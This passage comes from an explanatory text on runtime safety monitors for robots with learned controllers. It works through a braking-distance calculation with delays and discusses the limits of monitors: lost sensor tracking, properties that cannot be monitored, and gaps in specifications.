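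The cloakroom robots from the Bristol experiment could use such a monitor, because they kept entering the red zone at the fire exit. Suppose, using invented figures, that a learned controller drives a robot straight towards the zone at 1 metre per second. The fallback controller brakes at 2 m/s², which stops the robot in 25 centimetres, so the monitor must switch to it when the robot is at least 25 centimetres from the zone.

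The handover takes time, however. Up to 0.1 seconds may pass before the next position reading, the check takes 0.05 seconds and the brakes need another 0.15 seconds to act. During those 0.3 seconds the learned controller might also speed up, at no more than 1 m/s². If v is the speed, a the greatest acceleration, b the braking rate and τ the delay, the robot may need a distance of

vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / 2b

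The first two terms give the distance travelled during the delay, and the last gives the braking distance from the higher speed.

| Delay | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| 0.3 s | 0.35 m | 0.42 m | 0.77 m |
| 1 s | 1.50 m | 1.00 m | 2.50 m |

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, if the monitor intervened only 25 centimetres from the red zone, the robot could cross the line before the brakes acted and stop about half a metre inside. The monitor therefore has to intervene at 77 centimetres. With a delay of one second, it would have to intervene at 2.5 metres, and in a room only 3.7 metres across, the fallback controller would control the robot much of the time.

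The calculation assumes only that the motors limit how fast the learned controller can accelerate the robot. Engineers can therefore guarantee that the robot stays out of the red zone without proving anything about the neural network, provided the brakes, monitor and position readings work as described.

Stopping is also not a good enough fallback here. A robot that stops just short of the red zone is standing in front of a fire exit, and after ten seconds it breaks the separate requirement about stationary robots. A better fallback controller would brake, turn round and drive away, but engineers would then have to verify that it avoids other robots as it does. Aircraft in flight can't stop, so they also need a different fallback.

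### What the property and the sensors leave out

The monitor needs the robot's current position. In the Bristol experiment, the cameras lost track of one robot for as long as 22.8 seconds. At a metre per second, it could have crossed the room several times in that time. A cautious design would hand over control whenever the latest position was too old, but it would also stop robots that were nowhere near the exit.

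Some requirements also cannot be checked as written. The property used for the alpha algorithm was that each robot will always eventually regain contact. However long a robot has been out of contact, it might still reconnect, so a monitor could never report a violation. Engineers would have to monitor a stricter property, such as regaining contact within 60 seconds, and decide whether that limit is right.

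A monitor checks a system against a specification, so it misses anything the specification omits. A monitor that checked the town's traffic lights against the contract would not detect the driver stuck on the side street.

Harel and colleagues describe a robot that parks customers' cars. A monitor could stop the robot whenever something blocks its path, but customters might reasonably ask whether the monitor would detect a child left in the back seat or a pet asleep under the car. A sensor pointed only at the road ahead would detect neither. Cameras inside and under the car would detect both, but the engineers would still have to specify what the robot should do when it finds a child.
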